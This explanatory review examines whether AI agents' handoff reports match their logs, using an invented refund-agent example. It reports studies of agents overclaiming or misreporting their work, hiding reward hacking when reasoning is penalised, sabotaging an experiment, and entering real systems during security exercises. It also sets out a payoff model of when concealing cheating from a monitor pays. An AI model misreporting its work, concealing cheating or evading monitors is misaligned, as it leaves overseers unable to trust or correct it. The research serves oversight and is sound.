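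- **Goal:** Refund each of the 400 listed customers once (entry 1).
- **Done:** Customers 1 to 136. The payment service confirmed every payment (entries 4 to 275). Do not repeat these.
- **Unknown:** Customer 137. The request went out at 20:47 and got no reply. The service may have paid it, lost it or still be processing it.
- **Changed:** The agent paused the nightly invoice job, which was enabled before (entries 2 and 3). The agent's reason was that the job still contained the billing error.
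- **Not started:** 263 refunds, for customers 138 to 400.
- **Not checked:** Whether the billing error still exists, and whether anyone has changed the job since the agent paused it.
- **Next:** Look up refund 137 by its key. The exact key is in entry 276 and is valid until 20:47 tomorrow.
- **Source:** Log entries 1 to 277. Written at 21:10.

The prohibitions come first, separate from the description, because summaries often drop or soften them. Each includes an explicit instruction to stop, because stating the prerequisite alone did little in the blocker study. That study also gives good support for naming an owner, since its most dangerous handoffs left the approval to nobody in particular. If possible, the harness should copy the finance rule directly from the original task, as Wang and colleagues' program did with its instructions, so that no model can rephrase it.

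The "done" field needs the log to back it up because agents are poor at describing their own progress. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as files they had no permission to edit. The agents could stop and write a ticket for a person. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 of these tickets and found that 99.7% fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress or test results. It saw only the task and the ticket, so it could judge whether a ticket was complete but not whether it was true.

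The instruction not to repeat the payments is useful even after the word "done". Li and colleagues examined 114 takeovers in which the note recorded an address change as complete, and in two of them the successor made the change again. That is a low rate for address changes, but for payments the harness should also block any second request for a customer it has already paid, because wording alone won't prevent every repeat.

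"Unknown" and "not checked" correspond to the uncertainty field in *Handoff Debt*, whose pytest case shows what can happen when a note leaves a result unclear. "Changed" combines that study's lists of altered files and possible rollbacks. "Changed" also states the pause as a fact and the billing error as the agent's reason for it. The evidence on anchoring supports separating the two, though only indirectly.

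Copying the idempotency key exactly matters because a paraphrase of it is useless, and agents sometimes fail to pass on exact strings. In 29 of 292 software builds in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the agent coordinating the work knew an exact field name that the finished program needed but never passed it to the agent writing the code.

The recommended next step has the weakest support. In *Handoff Debt*, some successors trusted their predecessor's interpretation too much and continued with a bad approach. The refund note therefore recommends a lookup, which changes nothing even if the agent or the note's author has misunderstood the situation.

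The entry numbers let the responder trace any line to its evidence. *Switch-SWE* (2026) supports this combination of a short account and selected history. When coding agents switched between unfinished tasks, giving them a brief summary of the current task's state and the relevant history raised the share they completed by 5.5 to 15.5 percentage points.

All of this evidence comes from agents taking over from other agents, so applying it to a human responder is an inference. That inference is probably safest for the basic contents of the note. A person also needs some record of the doubt about customer 137, and the five-part hospital handover, which is written for people, has similar contents.

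The inference from agents to people is weaker for the format of the record. Agents often did best with the full trace, but they don't get tired or have an invoice job due in a few hours. A responder may find the short note more useful than an agent would, and may be more likely to stop reading after it. The stop labels could also work differently, since people know that some rules allow exceptions in an emergency, while the executors were told to obey the labels. The results on strong and weak models don't show whether anchoring would affect a person as it did the strong models or the weak ones. A responder might know far more than the agent about the company's billing and far less about this run.

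The note will also go out of date as soon as the responder acts on it. If they settle refund 137 and issue 100 more before going off shift, Liu's results suggest that whoever writes the next note should start from the updated log rather than from this note.

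## Comparisons of agents' reports with their logs

The facts in the refund note came from the log because the agent stopped before it could write a report. When an agent finishes its run, the successor usually has a report from it, which is shorter than the log and much easier to read. Researchers can test whether a report is good enough to replace the log by comparing the two.

### Reviews that skipped files

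*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) presents a controlled test called OverclaimBench. Each task gives an agent a folder of files to review and asks for a one-page brief that states what the review covered. The five tasks are a security audit of a billing service, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release payments software, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on a software team's backlog. Nothing obstructs the agent, and each folder is small enough for any of the eight proprietary models to take in at once.

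Those eight models and four open ones attempted each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

A program used the trace to work out which files each agent had touched. A file counted as touched if a tool result contained at least one line found only in that file, whether the main agent or a subagent had made the call. Seeing the file's name was not enough. The rule is still lenient, because an agent would count as having touched all 240 proofs if it ran one search that returned a single distinctive line from each.

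Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. For each of these runs, a language model compared the agent's final message and brief with the list of untouched files. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and didn't disclose the gap in another 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4% after rounding. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

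In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. A reader could catch that by glancing at the log. The omission in GPT-5.6 Terra's report on the payments release is harder to catch. Terra correctly wrote that the agent had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but left out that the agent had never opened 85 of them.

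We can infer little about ordinary reviews from the 67.9% figure. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they made the folders large and scattered because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The task design is a weaker explanation for the 80.4% figure, because the prompt asked what the review covered and an agent that had skipped files could have avoided a misleading report by admitting it. The judging model gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, though that doesn't show that a person would have agreed with it.

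### Delegation and missed defects

Agents can cover more files by sharing the reading with subagents. To test whether this also makes reports more accurate, Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 600 |
| Runs with untouched files | 342 | 195 |
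| Share of those that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation therefore reduced the total number of misleading reports, because more reviews were complete. But when a review with subagents had gaps, the report almost never disclosed them. One possible reason is that the main agent had no information about what its subagents had skipped, but the experiment didn't test this. Whatever the reason, a person taking over delegated work should also ask for the subagents' logs.

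Each task also contained between one and four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response somebody had switched off. The share of defects that agents missed depended on how their review had gone:

| Type of review | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 32.4% |
| Agent left files out and did not disclose it | 42.0% |
| Agent left files out and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
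| Agent left files out and admitted it | 76.8% |

Reviews in which the agent falsely claimed completeness missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of reviews that touched every file. Honest but incomplete reviews did worst, partly because many of them were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot. An agent that admits a gap may still miss defects, but its successor knows where to look. In one proof review that missed one of three defects, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap.

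### How much of the log a report covers

Planted tasks can't show what reports look like in everyday work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for that in their collection of developers' sessions, comparing the last message of each session with its log. They define omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. With L for the log and R for the report,

omission = 1 − (actions in L that a claim in R matches) / (all actions in L).

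Their other measure, recoverability, asks how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report alone. A language model reads the report and lists the actions it implies, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. The score is an F1 score, which balances how much of the list is right against how much of the log it covers:

recoverability = 2 × (actions listed correctly) / (actions listed + actions in L).

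Suppose an agent reads six files, makes two edits and runs the tests twice. It then reports, "I fixed the date bug and the tests pass." The two claims match one edit and one test run, which are two of the ten actions, so omission is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. If a reader lists one edit and one test run, recoverability is 2 × 2 / (2 + 10), or 0.33.

In the real sessions, reports mentioned only about one action in eleven (average omission was 0.906), and recoverability averaged 0.20. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so high omission barely indicates that the work went badly.

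Any summary has to leave out most actions, and the published averages are not far from what the lengths of the sessions and reports alone would produce. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so even if all four claims were perfect, the report would have an omission of 0.93. A reader who correctly listed one action per claim would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13.

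The comparison also compares one message with a whole session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced 82.9% of the sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a median of five user messages per Claude Code session in an overlapping collection, so the agent may well have described its earlier work in earlier replies.

Omission also counts every action equally, which is a bigger problem for someone taking over. Suppose the refund agent had finished its run, taking one action to pause the invoice job and 400 to pay customers. A report that read "I refunded all 400 customers" would have an omission of 0.998. Adding "and I paused the nightly invoice job" would lower it only to 0.995, but without those words nobody would know to switch billing back on.

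### Reports that drift towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the report with the plan that the agent had stated earlier. They measure how far the agent departed from its plan P as

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|.

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |P| is the number of planned steps. A further measure, the repair index, is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log:

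repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|.

If an agent plans to read, edit and test, but never runs the tests, the divergence is 1/3. If it reports doing all three steps anyway, every reported step is in the plan but only two are in the log, so the repair index is 3/3 − 2/3, or 1/3.

Across 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. Reports matched what agents did when they followed their plans, but the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead (the correlation between the index and divergence was 0.55).

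Checking an agent's report against its plan could mislead even a careful responder. Suppose the refund agent had planned to restart the invoice job after the last refund, dropped that step, and then reported a restart. The responder might take the agreement between the plan and the report as confirmation, although the agent wrote both. Only the log could show that the restart never happened.

The measure is coarse, since it compares types of action and most reports contain only a few claims. It also does not show why the drift occurs. An agent may have lost track of what it did, or it may have used the plan as an outline for the summary.

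### Whether missing details matter

A better test of the brevity objection is whether a report answers the questions a reader would have. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 37 software repairs. The agent worked in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risk. After each stage, a language model wrote questions about the state of the work. Another copy of the model answered them, once from all the reports so far and once from the full record.

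It answered 92.7% of 4,799 questions correctly from the full record and 52.0% from the reports. It answered 73.6% correctly with the text that had appeared in the terminal, which was about four times as long as the reports.

Many of the questions were about minor details, so Xu and colleagues had two models pick out the ones that mattered for a supervisor's decisions. On the questions that both models picked, the score was still only 55.3% from the reports, compared with 91.4% from the full record. In one repair to Django, a web framework, the agent discovered that under certain settings, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices, but its reports didn't convey this.

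Length explains part of the gap. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, the share of correct answers rose by around eight percentage points, but the new reports still left out much of what the originals had omitted.

Reports also often mentioned a fact without giving enough detail. Two people checked a sample of the facts that readers could not recover, and judged that 55% and 59% of them were lost this way. Adding the relevant evidence helped, though the researchers chose that evidence knowing the question, while adding another bare mention did not. For the refunds, a report that says only "one payment timed out" would need to add the customer's number, the time of the request and its key before someone could act on it.

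These results depend on questions that a model wrote from the full record, which favours details found only there, and the 37 repairs were not a random sample. But the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, so the missing information was usually still available to them. In a planned handoff, a successor can ask for it before the agent stops, but that may not be possible after a forced takeover.

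### Side effects missing from the report

Changes to a live database can be harder for a successor to notice than software repairs, which leave most of their changes in files. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open models risky tasks, such as freeing disk space or clearing test data, and measured what each agent changed.

The agent did damage in 739 trials. In 123 of these it left no report, nearly always because it had reached its limit of 15 turns. It wrote reports in the other 616, but at least 26 of them missed or denied the change. In total, about a fifth of the damaging trials had no usable report. The true share may be higher, because an automatic check passed any report that named the changed object, and nobody reread the reports that passed.

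Running out of turns was therefore much more common here than false reporting. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to find what needs restoring by comparing the database before and after the run instead of relying on the report. Larger models may report better or worse than those in the study.

Agents can also notice a danger and leave it out of their reports. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) concerns files that have the same name as a software library, so that a program loads them instead. In 62 trials, such a file ran hidden code. Agents expressed awareness of the risk somewhere in the trace in 46 of these, but only 13 final reports mentioned the security issue. In three of the 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. A responder who read only those three reports would have had a false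 reason to stop investigating.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines reports of agents harming people's files outside experiments. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21%, it recognised the harm and apologised. People tend to report damage they have noticed, so these percentages can't show how often agents cause harm that nobody notices.

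### Claims that the log does not support

Agents can also claim too much in their reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked claims by hand, including "All tests pass", which came from a session in which every command had only searched the text of the test files. In another report, the agent announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge code changes), but the log contained no command that created one.

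Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common unsupported claims are. When simple text matching could not settle whether the log supported a claim, they had a language model decide. They then coded 99 of these claims by hand. The model accepted 66 and the human coder accepted 36. Cohen's kappa for their agreement was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They published the resulting rate of unsupported claims, 35.3%, but drew no conclusions from it. The same model helped to match claims with actions for the omission score. Accepting matches too readily there would have made reports look more complete than they were.

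For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), one researcher checked 435 reports against the records of the work, and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and more than one in 100 of those. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because a test was missing, or if the records couldn't settle it. Strict marking therefore probably didn't inflate the figure, though Yang and colleagues warn that it describes their sample and not the whole collection.

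To see what goes wrong, they also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The table gives a case from each of their four categories, with an invented equivalent for the refunds. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

| Category | Share | Case | Refund equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository | "All refunds are complete", with customer 137 unresolved |
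| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 pending tasks when the list held ten | "137 payments confirmed", when the log confirms 136 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating it as the cause | "The payment service is down", after one timeout |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy on the strength of a check on the old one | Customer 136's confirmation offered as proof for customer 137 |

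Agents had done real work before making many of these claims. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but then sent the changes to the wrong place. A responder who checked only that the tests had passed would find nothing wrong.

The shares in the table reflect what users notice. Users notice within minutes when a fix doesn't work, but they may never discover that the explanation for a working fix is wrong, so faulty explanations could be more common than the table suggests.

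Correcting a false claim took a median of three further user turns (average 4.29) and 5.6 minutes of recorded time (average 12.7). The recorded time includes the agent's responses and tool calls but not the gaps before each user message, so people may have spent much longer on the problem.

### What developers complain about

Tang and colleagues studied the same problem by searching 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, 22.58% of which involved inaccurate self-reporting. That percentage is a share of complaints, not sessions, and it excludes false reports that developers didn't notice or worked around without objecting.

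In more than a quarter of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, often by reporting a condition as met when it wasn't. In the refunds example, the agent could report that finance had approved the twelve large payments when it hadn't. This is more dangerous than a vague handoff note because the person taking over would see no reason to hold the payments.

Agents rarely corrected themselves. Of the episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49% needed the developer to push back, and the agent fixed the problem unprompted in 2.99%. Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution, though, so these percentages may not hold for the rest.

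Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints per user message fell, but inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of them. The rise in that share was not statistically significant within code editors or command-line tools taken separately. Command-line sessions had more reporting problems and became more common over the period, which could explain some of the overall increase. The increase therefore does not necessarily mean that agents become less honest as they become more capable.

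The field studies also share data, so they give one another less independent support than their number suggests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, Yang and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. Yang and colleagues also began their search for admitted errors with complaints that Tang and colleagues had labelled. Tang and colleagues added 14,789 sessions from another source, but all this evidence comes from programming, and none of it covers private company systems, where a refund agent would work.

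These studies also don't measure how often people make false claims about their own work. The closest comparison is *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), which scores how well pull request descriptions match the code changes. Agents' descriptions did about as well as people's, with average similarity scores of 0.94 and 0.93 on one measure. A single false sentence about passing tests would barely lower such a score, so this is weak evidence that agents are as reliable as people. It does suggest that agents usually describe the right piece of work.

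### Checking a report automatically

If a log exists, software can check the report before anyone relies on it. Yang and colleagues built a tool for this called FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It works in three steps:

1. It takes the full report and the trace up to that point, without any later complaints or corrections.
2. It picks out the claims that someone could check and compares each with the trace, guided by the four categories. For a claim of success, for example, it considers which parts of the task and which conditions the evidence covers.
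3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with the wording, the evidence and a reason.

The researchers compared it with the same model using a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, on 2,356 claims that they had labelled themselves:

| | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it found | 87% | 60% |
| Alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

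Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. In one case, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", but FaithDetector found that the saved code used a "Load more" button. In another, FaithDetector wrongly flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, but nobody had checked that it was there.

About one in eight unfaithful claims still got through, so people shouldn't treat a clean result as conclusive when money is at stake. The tool also needs a trace that contains the relevant facts. It could catch a report that customer 137 had been paid, because the log shows only a timeout, but it couldn't find out whether the payment had gone through.

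Searching the log for each fact in the report is a simpler check, but it fails when the fact appears in the log in a different context. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled by hand 256 numerical claims from research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. A search for the number alone accepted between 87% and 95% of these misplaced numbers. In the refund log, a search for "paid" would find 136 matches, none of them about customer 137.

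Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around each number with the source. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. They also traced most of the claims it did not certify, so a failed check was poor evidence that a claim was false. A responder can use such a tool to decide which claims to look up first, starting with any that would lead them to pay someone, restart something or leave a problem alone.

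## Experiments on recorded reasoning and on training agents to report

Comparing a report with the log can show what an agent did, but rarely why. The refund log contains one reason for pausing the invoice job, supplied by the agent itself. A responder who wants more can read the agent's recorded reasoning, if the harness kept any. Researchers have tested how far people can trust such reasoning and whether training can make agents report their work more honestly.

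### Goals, reasons and causes

Suppose the refund agent wrote this before pausing the job: "I'm refunding customers for a billing error. The invoice job still contains the error, so I'll pause it." Here the agent states a goal (refunding the customers) and a reason for pausing the job (the error in it).

The agent's stated reason for pausing the invoice job may be true without being the actual cause, meaning whatever would have had to be different for the agent to leave the job alone. Perhaps the agent had noticed that the job was slowing down its payments, and would have paused it even without the error. If the responder then restarts the job once the error is fixed, that might disrupt the remaining refunds.

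The responder can compare the stated goal with the original request and ask an engineer whether the error is still there. Finding the cause of the agent's behavior takes an experiment, in which someone changes the supposed cause and sees whether the agent still acts the same way.

Even so, there is a good case for reading the reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one OpenAI model to check another for reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the intended task. They found that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls such monitoring promising but imperfect, and warns that it may be fragile.

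Reasoning is also more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, according to a Google DeepMind study described by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Pausing a job takes a single command, so an agent could do it without writing down any of its reasons.

### Anthropic's resampling experiments

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them with it. The models often wrote that the systems they found were part of the exercise, and Anthropic concluded that they had believed this.

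In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone. By then it had tested the statements with a method called resampling:

1. Researchers choose a point in the transcript shortly before the action they want to explain, and discard everything after it.
2. They edit what remains, for example by adding a sign that the system is real, or by inserting a sentence into the model's own reasoning.
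3. They run the model from that point many times, with and without the edit. In longer continuations, another Claude model simulates the tool results.
4. A language model judges whether each run contains the action, and the researchers compare the rates.

If an action depends on a belief, strong evidence against the belief should make the action less common. The table shows the results for the three models.

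| Model | Edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in about 88% of runs instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded its malicious software by the original route |
| Internal research model | A real company's name replaced by an invented one | It backed off in 0% of runs instead of 5.5% |
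| Internal research model | A statement in its reasoning that the target was real | It backed off in 100% of runs instead of 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing an established business | It acted on the company's site in about 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | It acted on the site in about 23% of runs, almost always only reading |

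Mythos 5 had repeatedly justified its actions by writing that it was in a simulation. Making this claim less plausible changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. The belief still affected its actions, since an unambiguous statement on the question stopped the original upload, although in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to do it instead.

Opus 4.7's stated reason was more consistent with its behaviour. It had written that the company was real but belonged to the exercise, and its behaviour did depend on whether it appeared to have permission. The internal model's results also suggest that written reasoning can influence what an agent does next, since one inserted statement changed that model's behaviour completely. The experiments show that a responder can't tell from the text alone which stated reasons are causes.

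Another test suggests how Mythos 5 went wrong. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its analyses of the model's internal activity only weakly suggested a mismatch with the text the model wrote.

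Part of the cause may have been the model's tendency to continue what it had already started. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. This is a reason for the harness to repeat a blocker such as "do not issue these 12 refunds" to a successor agent just before any payment, as well as including it in the handoff note.

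Resampling has limits. The edited transcript still contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it, and simulated tool results can't reproduce the original environment perfectly. Anthropic still trusts recorded reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Resampling also takes time and access to the model, so a responder with an invoice job due tonight is unlikely to run hundreds of simulated continuations.

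### Questions for a stopped agent

A responder could more easily use another of Anthropic's methods, inserting a question into the transcript and seeing how the model answers. A responder with the saved history and the same model can do this even after the agent has stopped, provided someone first disconnects the agent's tools so it can't send more payments.

The wording of the prompt makes a large difference to the answers. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not cover such a system. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise.

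Specific questions can also uncover hidden changes. In a separate Anthropic case study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a research experiment by replacing some of the experiment's data with zeros. The model let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly to attest to what it had done. For the refund agent, "Did you change any setting, and which tool call did it?" is a better question than "Is everything in order?" because the responder can check the answer in the log.

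### When penalties change the record

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result of a training accident at Google as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which developers may want to do when they see it writing about cheating. In a small training run that contributed to no released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the written reasoning as well.

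Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured hacking by counting those words would have wrongly concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

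In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence. Still, 63.6% of the hacks at the end of the penalised run were not silent, so the reasoning was less informative but still useful.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a simple mathematical model to explain when this should happen. Undetected cheating earns a reward of 1, and detected cheating earns nothing. All cheating costs k, and concealing it costs a further c. If a monitor catches open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with probability d_K, the average payoffs are

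open cheating = 1 − d_O − k

concealed cheating = 1 − d_K − c − k.

Concealed cheating therefore earns more on average than open cheating whenever d_O − d_K > c. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating, and that both costs are 0.05. Open cheating then earns 0.05 on average and concealed cheating earns 0.5. On a task the agent knows to be impossible, honest work earns nothing, so training favours concealment. Penalties alone would prevent this only if the monitor caught more than 90% of concealed cheating.

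In this model, concealment means any cheating that the monitor catches less often, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. An example is taking the same shortcut without writing about it first. The model also predicts that the penalty can work on tasks the agent is confident of solving, where honest work earns more reward.

Training can put pressure on a model's reasoning indirectly. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes training a small model with a penalty on words in its final output only. Since the output follows from the reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning can make an innocent-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both. A team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model penalised for drifting too far from its original behaviour cheated with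 unfaithful reasoning, while the model without that penalty cheated with faithful reasoning. Two runs are weak evidence of a general effect, but a company can't assume that its agent's reasoning is free of such pressure just because nobody graded it.

Models with new designs may do more of their reasoning internally, leaving the harness less to record. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that the model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that works outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

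### Training for explanations that people can check

One way to improve a record is to train a model to write for a reader who checks it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with three kinds of model:

- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A "helpful" prover earns its reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
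- A "sneaky" prover earns its reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The training repeats in rounds, so the verifier learns from the sneaky prover's tricks, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that a more careful verifier will accept. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The same method can therefore produce errors that are harder for people to spot.

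Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate, an effect called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the original solver unchanged and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so that others can verify them. The solver kept its accuracy, and the rewritten solutions appeared easier to check, though human studies are still needed to measure by how much.

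A separate model that writes a handoff note from an agent's log has a similar task, but the log may lack a fact that the responder needs, whereas a solution to a problem contains the steps needed to check it.

### Confessions

An agent's final report usually has to satisfy whoever grades the task, so admitting failure may lower the agent's reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) separates admissions of failure from the reward for the task. After its main answer, the model receives a message requesting a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and limits that the answer should have met, analyses whether the answer met each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

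During training, a separate reward model scores the confession on whether its list is complete, its analysis is accurate and it covers the uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another for reporting the cheating.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. The average probability that the model disobeyed an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Taken literally, this is a share of all answers, so if the model had disobeyed in half of them, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

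In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. One task asked for sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting words, so the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge gave its answers higher scores while their true accuracy fell. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

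Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by how hard honesty is compared with deception. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling them, so the hack has the higher expected reward. When the model then has to confess, it can show exactly how it hacked the tests, which is easy to write and verify. As long as the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, confessing honestly has a higher expected reward than a lie that would fool the judge half the time.

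The argument is strongest when the model deliberately took a shortcut and left visible evidence. It is much weaker when the judge cannot verify an admission or the model doesn't know it made a mistake. Most missed confessions in OpenAI's tests came from genuine confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions. An agent that wrongly believed it had paid customer 137 would probably not confess.

Training also made one result worse. In a test where models had a motive to do badly on purpose, the trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers without giving the motive, so a responder would know what was wrong with the work but not why the agent had done it.

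Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with recorded reasoning as evidence for a monitoring model. The monitor did worse with confessions in many tests and better in some. They note that those tests mostly measured the influence of hints and biases, which confessions weren't designed to reveal. Confessions follow fixed questions, so they may miss a problem nobody thought to ask about that free reasoning might reveal. But confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning before its answer, so they may still work with models whose reasoning is harder to read.

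OpenAI describes the method as a small-scale proof of concept. The method also requires an answer for the agent to confess about, and the agent may not have given one before a forced takeover. A harness could request a confession at regular points in a long run, or as soon as the agent stops, but OpenAI didn't test this.

### Rewards tied to the log

Several works from 2026 suggest rewarding accurate reports during ordinary agent training, because a grader who reads only the final message can't tell whether the agent did the work it claims. Smyth and colleagues suggest this problem as a possible source of the false claims in their tests.

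*Learning What to Change* (2026) shows how much a text-only grader can miss. In 180 trials of an educational agent that maintained students' records, the agent's text passed in 93.9%, but the records ended in the right state in only 51.1%. In 84 trials, the agent caused a side effect that broke the rules. The study therefore bases rewards on the records before and after the run, as well as the steps between.

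*Signed RL Environments* (2026) applies a similar check to reports. One of its three training tasks rewards an agent for reporting test results honestly. The easy way to appear finished breaks a requirement that is visible only in the record of the run. An agent that exhausts its budget is told that time is up and gets three more turns to write its report. The refund harness could use the same rule for runs that reach their limit.

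Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the task and the report separately. To test this scoring, they suggest keeping the work fixed and comparing an overstated report, a faithful one and one with too many caveats. All three should get the same task score, but only the faithful one should score well for reporting. The test needs the third report because an agent could otherwise learn to call everything uncertain. A refund report that cast doubt on all 137 payments would not falsely claim success, but it would hide the one payment that needs attention.

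These rewards can fail in the same way as Google's penalty. Yang and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade an imperfect detector. They cite a simulator that learned to add assurances of success because these raised its scores without making it more accurate.

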